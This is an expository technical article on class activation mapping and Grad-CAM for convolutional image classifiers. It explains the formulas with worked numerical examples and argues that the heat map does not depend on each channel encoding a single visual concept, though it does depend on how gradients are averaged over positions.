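# Do convolutional channels encode separate visual concepts, and does Grad-CAM need them to?

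## What is a channel, and what is it assumed to stand for?

A class activation map is a heat map that shows which parts of an image contributed to an image classifier's output. For a photograph labelled "tiger cat", the map for that label is usually bright over the cat and dark elsewhere. Doctors and engineers use these maps to check whether a network used the right evidence, such as the lesion in an X-ray rather than a scanner artefact. The maps are computed from the internal activations of convolutional neural networks, which became the standard networks for image recognition after 2012.

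The first such method, class activation mapping (CAM), dates from 2015 and works only for networks with a particular final stage. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) followed a year later, works for nearly any convolutional network and became a standard tool. Both methods take the outputs of one layer, called channels, multiply each by a single number and add up the results to produce a heat map. The usual explanation is that each channel detects its own visual pattern, such as a dog's face or a wheel, so the sum shows where the image contains the patterns that count in favour of the class. This explanation combines claims about what makes a channel active with claims about what the rest of the network does with it. The formulas for the heat map contain no term for which pattern a channel detects.

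### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids into another. For each output grid, the layer has a kernel, a small block of weights with one slice per incoming grid. To get one output number, the layer places the kernel over a patch of the input, multiplies each value in the patch by the weight over it, and adds up the products from all the slices. Moving the kernel one step gives the next number. The weights are set during training and stay the same at every step.

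The textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* works through a small example. The input is two 3×3 grids, one with the numbers 0 to 8 and the other with 1 to 9. The kernel has a 2×2 slice for each grid, with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 4. The first slice gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 over the top left patch and the second gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37, so the first output number is their sum, 56. The other three positions give 72, 104 and 120. A second kernel, with every weight larger by one, gives 76, 100, 148 and 172. A third, with every weight larger by one again, gives 96, 128, 192 and 224.

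Each of the three outputs in this example is a **channel** of the layer. Papers also call it a unit, a filter or a neuron. The grid of values that channel k takes on one image is its **feature map**, written A_k. The first channel's feature map is the 2×2 grid 56, 72, 104, 120. Grouping the same numbers by position instead gives the **activation vector** a(p), which lists the values of all the channels at position p. At the top left position, it is (56, 76, 96). Much of the disagreement about what channels mean is over whether to treat feature maps or activation vectors as basic.

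After the weighted sum, most convolutional layers apply a rectified linear unit, or **ReLU**, which replaces every negative number with zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, put the whole computation into one line, which with v_k for the kernel of channel k and x(p) for the input patch around p reads

A_k(p) = max(v_k · x(p), 0).

A channel that ends in a ReLU is never negative, so it is easy to read its value as an amount of something, where zero means "absent" and a large number means "strongly present".

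Networks stack many such layers, with pooling steps in between that shrink the grids by keeping the largest or the average value of each small neighbourhood. The grids deep in the network are small and numerous. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examined networks whose fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 channels, each with a 13×13 feature map, which makes 169 activation vectors of 256 numbers. Every value depends on a limited patch of the original image, called its receptive field. For the pooled version of that layer, the architecture allows a receptive field 195 pixels wide, but the effective width was roughly 70 pixels. Zhou and colleagues measured this by covering 11×11-pixel squares at about 5,000 places per image and recording where this changed a channel's value.

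The last stage of the network turns the final feature maps into one number per class, the **class score** y. A function called softmax then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. CAM and Grad-CAM explain the score before the softmax, since the probability of "cat" can rise just because the score for "dog" falls.

The **gradient** of the score with respect to one value in a feature map, written ∂y/∂A_k(p), is the rate at which the score changes when that value alone increases slightly. If the gradient is 0.5, raising A_k(p) by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives these rates for all channels and positions in one backward pass.

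### CAM: exchanging two sums

CAM relies on global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean over all positions. Lin and colleagues had proposed it to replace the fully connected layers that classifiers of the time ended in. Those layers have a separate weight for every pair of input and output, and they tended to overfit the training images. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, Lin and colleagues' network had an error rate of 11.59% with a fully connected layer and 10.41% with global average pooling. Its last convolutional layer had one channel per class, and the mean of each channel went directly into the softmax as the class score, so each channel was by construction a map of confidence in its class.

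*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), by the same five researchers as the 2014 study of scene networks, introduced CAM. It kept the average pooling but no longer tied each channel to a single class. The researchers removed the fully connected layers from three classifiers (AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet), added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, averaged each channel over the image, and trained a linear layer that connects every channel to each of 1,000 classes. Each class score therefore draws on all 1,024 channels, and the architecture does not reserve any channel for a particular purpose.

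Take one class, and let w_k be the learned weight that connects channel k to it. With Z positions in each feature map, the score is

y = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_p A_k(p).

The formula leaves out the constant bias term, which the researchers set to zero because it made next to no difference to accuracy. The expression first averages each channel over positions and then adds up the channels. Both sums are finite, so one may take them in the other order:

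y = (1/Z) Σ_p [ Σ_k w_k A_k(p) ].

The bracket contains one number for each position, and the grid of these numbers is the class activation map. The class score is exactly the mean of the map, so a position with the value 8 contributes 8/Z to the score. To display the map, software enlarges it to the size of the image.

In an example with two channels and four positions, suppose the first channel has the values 4, 2, 0, 0 and the class weight 2, and the second has the values 0, 1, 3, 0 and the class weight −1. The channel means are 1.5 and 1, so the class score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. Adding the weighted channels at each position gives a map with the values 8, 3, −3 and 0, whose mean is also 2. The third position lowers the class score because only the second channel is active there, and its weight is negative.

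The maps located objects well. The researchers drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and measured the result on the test images of the 2014 ImageNet localisation benchmark, where at least one of five guesses must have both the right class and a well-placed box. With one box for each of the five likeliest classes, their best network had an error of 42.9%, although it was trained without boxes. Using a mix of tight and loose boxes for the three likeliest classes reduced the error to 37.1%. An AlexNet trained with boxes had an error of 34.2%. These figures are good evidence that the heat maps highlight the right places, but they give no evidence about what any single channel responds to, since the score and the map both use the channels only in a weighted sum.

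### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

CAM needs the class weights w_k, and most networks do not have them, because further layers lie between the last feature maps and the scores. To use CAM on such a network one has to replace its final stage and train it again, usually at some cost. For VGG-16, a common classifier, the share of images whose top guess was wrong rose from 30.38% to 33.40% after the change. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the surgery by reading the weights off the gradients. The method has three steps, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents in the same order:

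1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in every feature map of the chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one.
2. Average the gradients of each channel over all positions. This gives the **channel weight** α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂y/∂A_k(p).
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero. The heat map at position p is ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(p) ).

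The last ReLU is a display choice, unrelated to the ReLUs inside the network. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to see only what raises the class score, and reasoned that negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without this ReLU, their maps sometimes covered more than the target object and located it less accurately.

If the network does end in average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives back CAM. In the formula for the score, the value A_k(p) appears once, with the factor w_k/Z in front of it. Hence

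∂y/∂A_k(p) = w_k / Z at every position p,

and the average of Z equal numbers is that same number, so α_k = w_k/Z. Every channel weight is the CAM weight divided by the same constant. In the example above the gradients are 0.5 for the first channel and −0.25 for the second, and the Grad-CAM map is 2, 0.75, 0, 0, which is the CAM map divided by four with the negative value removed. The constant disappears when software rescales the map for display.

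The published versions of the Grad-CAM paper differ over this constant. The 2016 text gives α_k = w_k, while in the 2019 revision Selvaraju and colleagues state that the two agree up to the factor 1/Z. The 2016 equation is correct if pooling sums each channel instead of averaging it, as *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* does, because each gradient is then w_k and so is their mean.

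Selvaraju and colleagues describe α_k as a "partial linearization" of everything above the chosen layer. Grad-CAM treats the score as a linear function of the channels, with one slope per channel. This is exact for the network with average pooling and an approximation for any other. In VGG-16, which has fully connected layers, the slope can vary between positions and between images, and α_k is an average of the slopes on one image. The approximation did not hurt localisation much. On unmodified VGG-16, Grad-CAM missed in 56.51% of images with one guess and 46.41% with five, against 57.20% and 45.14% for CAM on the retrained version.

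### How channels came to stand for patterns

The idea that a single channel has a meaning is older than CAM. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trace it to computer vision before deep learning, when engineers designed features by hand. These features, such as a histogram of the colours in a region, were often easy to interpret. Researchers later tried to interpret the hidden units of neural networks in the same way, by finding the images that activated a unit most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this assumes the units form a "distinguished basis", meaning that the axes corresponding to individual units are more meaningful than any other axes through the same space. They doubted this because the images that most activated random mixtures of units formed sets that looked just as coherent.

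The most influential pictures of that period came from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They chose one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and projected it back to the pixels by running the layers approximately in reverse. This showed the structure in the image that had caused the activation. They did this for each channel's nine strongest activations in a large set of images. In the fourth layer they found channels whose nine examples were dogs' faces or birds' legs, and in the fifth, channels for keyboards and for whole dogs. For one channel, the nine image patches seemed to have nothing in common until the projections picked out the grass in the background of each. The pictures are persuasive, but they show only what activates a channel most strongly, not what activates it moderately.

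Zhou and colleagues measured how often a channel responds to one recognizable theme. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on 1.3 million images of objects and the other on 2.4 million images of scenes such as bedrooms and bookstores. For each channel, they showed paid annotators the 60 image regions that activated it most and asked them to name the common theme and mark the regions that did not fit. In every layer, about 60% of the channels had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the regions. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, many channels responded to particular objects, even though the training labels named only scenes. Fifteen channels responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp.

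Of the 256 channels in the same layer, 115 did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training had been incomplete or that these channels described scenes by texture or by parts, and they explicitly allowed for other kinds of representation alongside objects. Detectors for nameable objects emerged without explicit training for them, but they made up somewhat more than half of one layer, not all of it. Later work, especially a method called Network Dissection, measured the match between channels and concepts more strictly.

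The CAM paper, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, states the finding without this qualification. Its introduction opens with the statement that units in various layers of convolutional networks behave as object detectors. Most later explanations depend on a passage that follows the derivation of the heat map. There the researchers cite the scene study and Zeiler and Fergus, and write that they expect each unit to respond to "some visual pattern within its receptive field". A feature map then records where its unit's pattern is present, and the class activation map is "a weighted linear sum of the presence of these visual patterns".

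The passage begins with the word "intuitively" and comes after the formulas, where the researchers have already swapped the order of the sums to show that each position contributes a share of the score. The patterns are there to explain what those contributions represent. The evidence for the patterns came from earlier studies of other layers, since the 1,024-channel layers in the CAM networks were new.

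Selvaraju and colleagues used the idea to decide where to apply their method. They argued that late convolutional layers offer the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail, because the neurons there respond to class-specific information "(say object parts)". Their derivation doesn't depend on the idea either, but their terminology reflects it. They call the channel weights "neuron importance weights", and the 2019 version also builds text explanations from the names of the highest-weighted channels.

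The account has hardly changed since. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches automatically for new weighting formulas. It describes the whole family of methods by saying that each feature map highlights specific aspects of the image, and that high values "point to the presence of a feature" while low values suggest its absence. The weights, it says, reflect how much each feature map influences the class.

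CAM's inventors offered this expectation as an intuition in 2015, but other recent work treats it as a requirement for using Grad-CAM. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or close relatives of it to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They list as one of the method's theoretical assumptions that each channel contains "independently meaningful visual patterns", and they argue against the careless use of Grad-CAM on transformers partly because transformers do not supply such channels. That objection depends on the premise that Grad-CAM needs meaningful channels on convolutional networks. Their complaint that authors fail to report which layer and which gradients they used is valid whether or not the premise is true.

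*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit more carefully, as "a smaller part of a neural network that can have an independent meaning". A channel is the simplest example, but the definition also covers weighted combinations of channels, and "can have" does not imply that every channel has one.

### Three claims in one sentence

A sentence such as "Each channel detects its own visual pattern, and its weight tells how much that pattern matters for the class" contains three separate claims about channels.

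The **one-concept claim** is that each channel responds to one human-recognisable pattern and to nothing else. For example, a channel would be active wherever there is a dog's face and inactive everywhere else. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) is about channels that fail the more demanding condition, "nothing else", because they respond to several unrelated concepts. The claim allows several channels to share a concept, so the fifteen building channels of the scene network do not contradict it.

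The **separate-effect claim** is that a channel's contribution to the score does not depend on the other channels. For example, a given activation in the dog-face channel would add the same amount to the "pomeranian" score whether or not a tennis-ball channel is also active. In symbols, y = b + Σ_k g_k(A_k), where y is the score, b is a constant and each function g_k depends only on the feature map A_k.

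The **uniform-effect claim** is that a channel affects the score equally at every position. For example, dog-face activation in the top left corner counts as much towards "pomeranian" as the same activation in the centre. In symbols, ∂y/∂A_k(p) has the same value for all p.

The one-concept claim is about the layers below the channel, which determine what image content activates it. The other two claims are about the layers above, which determine how that activity affects the score. Zeiler and Fergus saw this difference when they slid a grey square over test images and tracked both the strongest channel of the top convolutional layer and the classifier's output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output changed most when the square covered the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to human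 faces, while the score for the correct class depended on the dog. Identifying the pattern that activates a channel is therefore not enough to establish what drove the classification.

The separate-effect and uniform-effect claims are also independent of each other. The table gives four simple ways to compute a score from feature maps, where F_k is the mean of feature map k over all positions.

| How the score depends on the channels | Formula | Separate-effect claim | Uniform-effect claim |
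|---|---|---|---|
| Channel means, then one linear layer (the CAM network) | y = Σ_k w_k F_k | holds | holds |
| A weight of its own for every channel at every position | y = Σ_k Σ_p w_k(p) A_k(p) | holds | fails |
| Product of two channel means | y = F_1 F_2 | fails | holds |
| Two channels multiplied position by position | y = Σ_p A_1(p) A_2(p) | fails | fails |

In the second row the channels add up, but activation near the edge may count for less than activation in the middle. In the third row the gradient for the first channel is F_2/Z at every position, so position does not matter, but how much the first channel adds depends entirely on the second. A network with a score like the one in the last row responds to two patterns only where they coincide. The one-concept claim has no column because none of the formulas refers to what the channels respond to, so the claim could be true or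 false in any row. The CAM network in the first row, for example, would satisfy the other two claims even if every one of its channels responded to a mix of unrelated things.

There is some reason to expect a single channel to mix several concepts. The chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* warns against assuming that each channel learns its own feature independently. Training adjusts all the channels of a layer together to be "jointly useful", so an edge detector may be a direction in channel space, meaning a particular weighted combination of channels, rather than a single channel.

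Current proposals for better heat maps tend to challenge only one of the claims. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) challenges the uniform-effect claim. It argues that reducing a channel's gradients to one number discards "the spatial distribution of relevance within the channel", and its method keeps weights that vary over the image. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same objection to averaging, but its method still computes a coefficient for every channel, ranks the channels by their contribution to the class and fades out the lowest-ranked ones. This procedure makes most sense if channels contribute separately.

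## Does the heat map need each channel to stand for one concept?

Most explanations of Grad-CAM start from the one-concept claim, but the heat map does not depend on it. Before the final ReLU, the value of the map at position p is

h(p) = Σ_k α_k A_k(p) = α · a(p),

the inner product of the list of channel weights α and the activation vector a(p). The map shows only this sum, and a sum can be correct even when none of its terms has a clear meaning of its own.

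### A clean map from a mixed channel

Some channels in ordinary networks respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these channels polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel of the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate the channel as strongly as possible contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that all three have in common.

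A simplified version has two channels and four positions. Channel 1 responds to cat faces and to car fronts, and channel 2 responds only to cars. The network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, whose weights for the class "cat" are 1 and −1. (The table uses CAM's weights. Grad-CAM's are the same divided by four.)

| | Cat face | Background | Background | Car front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
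| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Map with weights 1 and −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map with weights 1 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The channel means are 2 and 1, so the cat score is 2 − 1 = 1, which is also the mean of the map 4, 0, 0, 0. The map highlights only the cat. Channel 1, the only channel with a positive weight, is just as active on the car, but channel 2 cancels it exactly there. Training favors weights like these because a classifier that gave every car a high cat score would make many mistakes.

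Two new units, r_1 = a_1 − a_2 and r_2 = a_2, can describe the same activations. Their feature maps are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 4, so one unit responds only to the cat and the other only to the car. The cat score depends only on r_1, with weights 1 and 0, and the heat map is again 4, 0, 0, 0. If instead r_1 = a_1 and r_2 = a_1 + a_2, the feature maps are 4, 0, 0, 4 and 4, 0, 0, 8, so both units respond to the cat and the car. The weights become 2 and −1, and the heat map is still 4, 0, 0, 0.

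The cancellation works only if all the weights stay in the sum. If someone drops the negative weight in the original network because only evidence for the class seems relevant, the map becomes 4, 0, 0, 4 and wrongly highlights the car, as the last row of the table shows. The same rule would change nothing with the pure cat and car units, because neither weight is negative. A method that alters channels one by one can therefore give different results depending on the choice of units. Grad-CAM's final ReLU avoids this problem because it acts on the total at each position, after the channels have cancelled.

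### The same map in every basis

The example is a case of a general result. A **change of basis** replaces each activation vector a(p) with r(p) = M a(p), where M is an invertible K×K matrix, the same at every position. Each new unit is then a weighted combination of the old channels. Because M is invertible, the rest of the network can begin by multiplying r(p) by M⁻¹, which recovers a(p), and then continue as before. The rewritten network gives the same scores for every image. Its Grad-CAM map follows in three steps:

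1. Since a(p) = M⁻¹ r(p), the chain rule gives the gradients for the new units: ∂y/∂r(p) = M⁻ᵀ ∂y/∂a(p), where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹.
2. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over positions. M is the same everywhere, so it comes out of the average, and the new weights are α′ = M⁻ᵀ α.
3. The new map at position p is α′ · r(p) = (M⁻ᵀ α)ᵀ M a(p) = αᵀ M⁻¹ M a(p) = α · a(p).

The input to the final ReLU is unchanged at every position, so the displayed map is unchanged too. For the pure cat and car units, M has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so M⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the cat weights change from (1, −1) to (1, 0).

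The derivation doesn't assume that the upper layers are linear, and it holds even if the separate-effect and uniform-effect claims are false. If they are false, α may be a poor summary of how the score depends on the layer, but it is equally poor in every basis.

The number of new units can also exceed the number of channels. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* presents a method that splits a mixed channel into several channels, each active for only one concept. If the parts add up to the original channel, and the rest of the network uses only their sum, each part has the original channel's weight. In the example, channel 1 splits into a cat part (4, 0, 0, 0) and a car part (0, 0, 0, 4), both with weight 1. Channel 2 still subtracts 4 at the car, so the map does not change. Such a split could make the network much easier to study without changing its heat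 maps.

Both parts of the derivation are well known outside the literature on heat maps. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the rewriting step to explain why the individual coordinates of a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word in a language model, have no special status. Multiplying the embedding by a random invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states that if a representation h becomes Ah, the weights w of a linear readout must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same result. The Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU is such a readout, repeated at every position.

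Yao and colleagues conclude from such rewritings that any quantity that can change while the model's computation stays the same belongs to the parameterisation, not to the model. By this standard, the channel weights describe one way of writing the network down, while the heat map has the same values in every rewritten version.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a converse for models whose outputs depend linearly on a final representation. If two such models give the same probabilities for every input and label, and their representations are varied enough, an invertible matrix A relates the representations and A⁻ᵀ relates the class vectors, up to a common shift. In a CAM network, this applies to the averaged channels but not to the feature maps before averaging, and two networks with identical scores can still have different heat maps.

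Swapping the first and fourth positions in both feature maps of the example leaves the channel means and the score unchanged, but the cat map becomes 0, 0, 0, 4 and highlights the car. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes the axiom that an explanation method should give identical results for any two networks with identical outputs, and notes that plain gradients satisfy it by the chain rule. Grad-CAM satisfies the axiom for changes of channel basis but violates it when rewriting the network moves activations to other positions. The heat map therefore needs each activation vector to describe the part of the image where the software displays it. Convolutional layers roughly ensure this through their receptive fields.

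The weighted sum does not need independently meaningful channels, so Wall and colleagues' objection that vision transformers lack them does not undermine it. Transformers do raise a question about position, because their attention layers move information between image patches, so an activation vector may describe something far from its own patch.

### Where the result stops

The derivation covers multiplication by a matrix but not the addition of constants. Suppose the second channel in the example becomes a_2 − 1, and the next layer adds the 1 back. The scores and gradients stay the same, but the map changes from 4, 0, 0, 0 to 5, 1, 1, 1, which faintly highlights the whole image. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the same weakness with pixel values. It compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other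 with values from −1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives different explanations for the two networks, while the gradient alone gives the same one. Grad-CAM also multiplies gradients by activations, so its map depends on which value counts as zero. After a ReLU, the existing zero is a natural choice because it means the channel is inactive.

The ReLU is also the best reason to think that the channel axes are special after all, since it acts on each channel separately. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which matrices one can apply before an activation function and undo after it. For the ReLU, these matrices can only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. Any other mixing can destroy information. For example, the ReLU turns the inputs (3, −3) and (5, −5) into (3,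 0) and (5, 0), which later layers can tell apart. If one first replaces (x_1, x_2) with (x_1 + x_2, x_2), the inputs become (0, −3) and (0, −5), and the ReLU turns both into (0, 0).

Godfrey and colleagues confirmed the difference on a small convolutional network. They transformed the values that enter a ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for 50 more epochs (passes through the data). Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings with rescaling did.

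The matrix M in the derivation must therefore act after the ReLU, on the same activations that Grad-CAM uses. Elhage and colleagues call a basis "privileged" when part of the architecture, such as a ReLU, singles it out. They expect this to encourage concepts to line up with channels, but not to guarantee it. That is a reason to look for concepts in single channels, but it does not make Grad-CAM's weighted sum depend on finding them. Individual channel weights can change even under the rewritings that the ReLU permits. For example, if a channel's activations are multiplied by ten and the next layer divides them by ten, the channel's weight falls to a tenth and the map stays the same.

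### A rotated AlexNet

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Single channels then matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. They point out that a network that first undoes the rotation can process the rotated channels exactly as the original network processed the unrotated ones. They concluded that a layer doesn't need interpretable channels to tell classes apart, and that learning to tell classes apart doesn't inevitably produce them.

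Rotating the network's channels also leaves the heat map unchanged at every position, for every image and class, apart from rounding errors. For a rotation, Q⁻ᵀ equals Q, so the channel weights rotate together with the activations and their inner product stays the same. Bau and colleagues did not compute Grad-CAM maps, so this result comes from the derivation. Their rotated network lost four fifths of the matched concepts, which should have damaged the map if it needed channels that match concepts.

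A rotation can also help find concepts. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) adds a virtual layer to a trained network. This layer multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and then maps them back, so the network's decisions stay the same. Groups of the new coordinates correspond to concepts. A Grad-CAM map computed from all the new coordinates would again equal the original map, so choosing a basis that separates concepts more clearly does not improve the map.

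### Where the evidence is and what the network saw there

Cancellation in a real network is rarely perfect. Suppose the cat weights in the example are 1 and −0.5 instead of 1 and −1. The map becomes 4, 0, 0, 2, with the car half as bright as the cat, and the score rises to 1.5. This map is faithful to the score, because if both channels became inactive at the car, the cat score would fall by 2/4 = 0.5, exactly the share that the map assigns to that position. A viewer who sees the label "cat" above a bright car may conclude that the network detected a cat there, but the map shows only that something at that position raised the cat score.

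The heat map would still glow over the car if each channel stood for one concept, so such channels would not have prevented the viewer's wrong conclusion. In the original channels, the mixed channel's response to the car adds to the cat score because channel 2 cancels only half of it. With pure cat and car units, the weights 1 and −0.5 become 1 and 0.5, so the car unit counts in favour of "cat", as it might if many cats in the training images sat on cars. Both descriptions are of the same network and give the same scores and the same map.

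Saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark influential parts of an image, are often criticized for showing where a model detects something but not what it detects there. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) calls this a fundamental problem, because a person may see something else in the same place. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) illustrates it with a photograph of a dog. The evidence map for "Siberian husky" can look essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", and people who see only the map for the correct class may come to trust it too much.

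Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their map for "tiger cat" locates the cat, but they write that the coarse map does not make clear why the network chose this particular kind of cat. To add detail, they multiply the map by a pixel-level picture computed with a modified form of backpropagation. The combination, called Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes.

### Do channel meanings make the map intelligible?

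A defender of the one-concept claim can accept all the algebra and still argue that it doesn't amount to an explanation. On this view, "this region contributed 4" is only arithmetic until someone says what the 4 consists of, and the CAM paper's visual patterns are what it consists of.

But viewers of a heat map do not see the channels. The original and the rotated AlexNet produce the same map, so viewers learn the same from both, even though far fewer concepts match single channels in the rotated one. The map's values can also be interpreted without knowing what each channel detects, because they are proportional to each position's contribution to the class score, exactly in a CAM network and approximately in others.

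Experiments with users suggest that people can make use of this kind of information but easily read too much into it. In tests with Guided Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the explanations helped untrained people to recognise the stronger of two networks, even when both made the same predictions. Other studies asked for more than the location of the evidence and got worse results:

- *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used networks trained on photographs with written captions, for which the researchers knew whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Participants saw four images with their saliency maps in each task and judged the importance of the two. The maps conveyed the right answer only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the class "cab", the picture mattered more, but with one of the networks people thought that the caption did.
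- In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the maps led participants to notice the highlighted features and to name them as important. The study warns that noticing a feature does not necessarily help people predict what the network will do. The maps may even distract from general properties of an image that have no particular location.
- *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested attention maps for a system that answers questions about images. Participants expected a correct answer when the map highlighted relevant areas, but they predicted the system's correctness no better than people who saw no map.

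These studies are only indirect evidence about whether the map needs each channel to stand for one concept, because they tested several kinds of map and none compared networks with pure channels to networks with mixed ones. But they fit the idea that viewers take the location from the map and recognise the concept themselves in the photograph. Making every channel pure would not change this, because the map adds the channels together before anyone sees them.

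The choice of layer provides a better argument that meaning matters. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps became progressively worse in earlier layers, where receptive fields are smaller and features are less semantic. This shows that the layer must contain information about the class, but individual channels need not encode it separately. If a weighted combination of channels separates cats from everything else, the same combination can be recovered after any invertible change of basis by using different weights.

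Early layers can also contain very pure channels. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain channels in an early layer of InceptionV1 detect curves of a particular orientation. One of the arguments is that a hand-built version behaves in much the same way. Few channels have such a well-documented meaning, but even a very pure curve detector gives only weak evidence that an image contains a cat.

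Channel meanings do matter when explaining why the car in the example is half bright, because the explanation depends on the separate terms of the sum. With the weights 1 and −0.5, the original channels give the car a value of 4 − 2 = 2, where the cat-and-car channel adds 4 and the car channel subtracts 2. The pure units give 0 + 2, all of it from the car unit. Anyone who takes the largest term as the reason would name a cat-and-car pattern in the first case and a car in the second, even though the network and image are the same.

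## What does averaging a channel's gradient over the image assume?

A change of basis leaves the heat map unchanged, whether or not the channel weights are any good. Averaging a channel's gradients into one weight loses nothing if the gradient is the same at every position. Some network designs guarantee this. In other networks, the gradient varies so much that the average has the wrong sign for part of the image.

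### Networks in which averaging loses nothing

A CAM network has the gradient w_k/Z at every position. The gradient is just as flat in any other network whose chosen layer feeds straight into global average pooling. The later layers receive only the channel means F_k, so the score is some function y = f(F_1, …, F_K), and the chain rule gives

∂y/∂A_k(p) = (1/Z) · ∂f/∂F_k.

The right-hand side doesn't contain p, whatever f is, even if it consists of several dense layers.

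If f is a single linear layer, the Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU also adds up to the class score minus the bias. With other functions it may not. For example, if the score is the product of two channel means, y = F_1 F_2, each channel's part of the map adds up to F_1 F_2, so the whole map adds up to twice the score.

Pooling followed by one linear layer is very common. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. For GoogLeNet, Selvaraju and colleagues report the same localisation errors for CAM and Grad-CAM, 60.09% with one guess and 49.34% with five, as the algebra requires.

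*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) in effect computes CAM maps for all classes at once, which gives each grid cell its own top-scoring class. For five ImageNet classifiers, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell on the labelled object in about 94% of images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, a ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of images correctly, but the correct class scored highest in at least one cell in 38.9%. Some of the difference arises because a grid allows many predictions per image, but averaging over positions can clearly hide local evidence.

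Calculating each cell's contribution exactly doesn't show where in the image its evidence came from. In the two transformer-based classifiers that Karjauv tested, at least one background cell predicted the object's class in about 90% of images. When Karjauv covered the object, that share fell to between 35% and 38%. Much of the evidence in the background cells had evidently come from the object, through attention layers that mix information across the image.

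### Positions with opposite effects

Two common designs break the uniform-effect claim. VGG-16 and AlexNet flatten their last feature maps into one long list and pass it to dense layers, which have a separate weight for every channel at every position. The other case is a layer with more convolutions after it. Suppose the next layer has channels B_j with kernel weights V_jk(d), where d is the offset between positions, and suppose a ReLU, average pooling and linear weights u_j follow. Then

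∂y/∂A_k(p) = (1/Z) Σ_j u_j Σ_d V_jk(d) · [B_j is active at p − d],

where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Without the ReLU, the bracket would always be 1 and the gradient would be the same everywhere except near the border. With it, the effect of an activation depends on which later channels are active nearby. A ResNet can therefore satisfy the uniform-effect claim at its last layer and violate it one layer earlier.

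Suppose a channel has the feature map A = (3, 3, 0, 0) and the gradient (2, −1, 0, 0), and the network's score is the sum of activation times gradient over the four positions, 6 − 3 = 3. The average gradient is 1/4, so the Grad-CAM map is (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0). It highlights the first two positions equally, although the second lowers the score. Setting the channel to zero at the second position would raise the score from 3 to 6.

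Positions where the channel is inactive also affect the average. If the last two gradients were −1 instead of 0, the score would still be 3, because those gradients multiply activations of zero. But the average would be −1/4, and the final ReLU would make the whole map blank.

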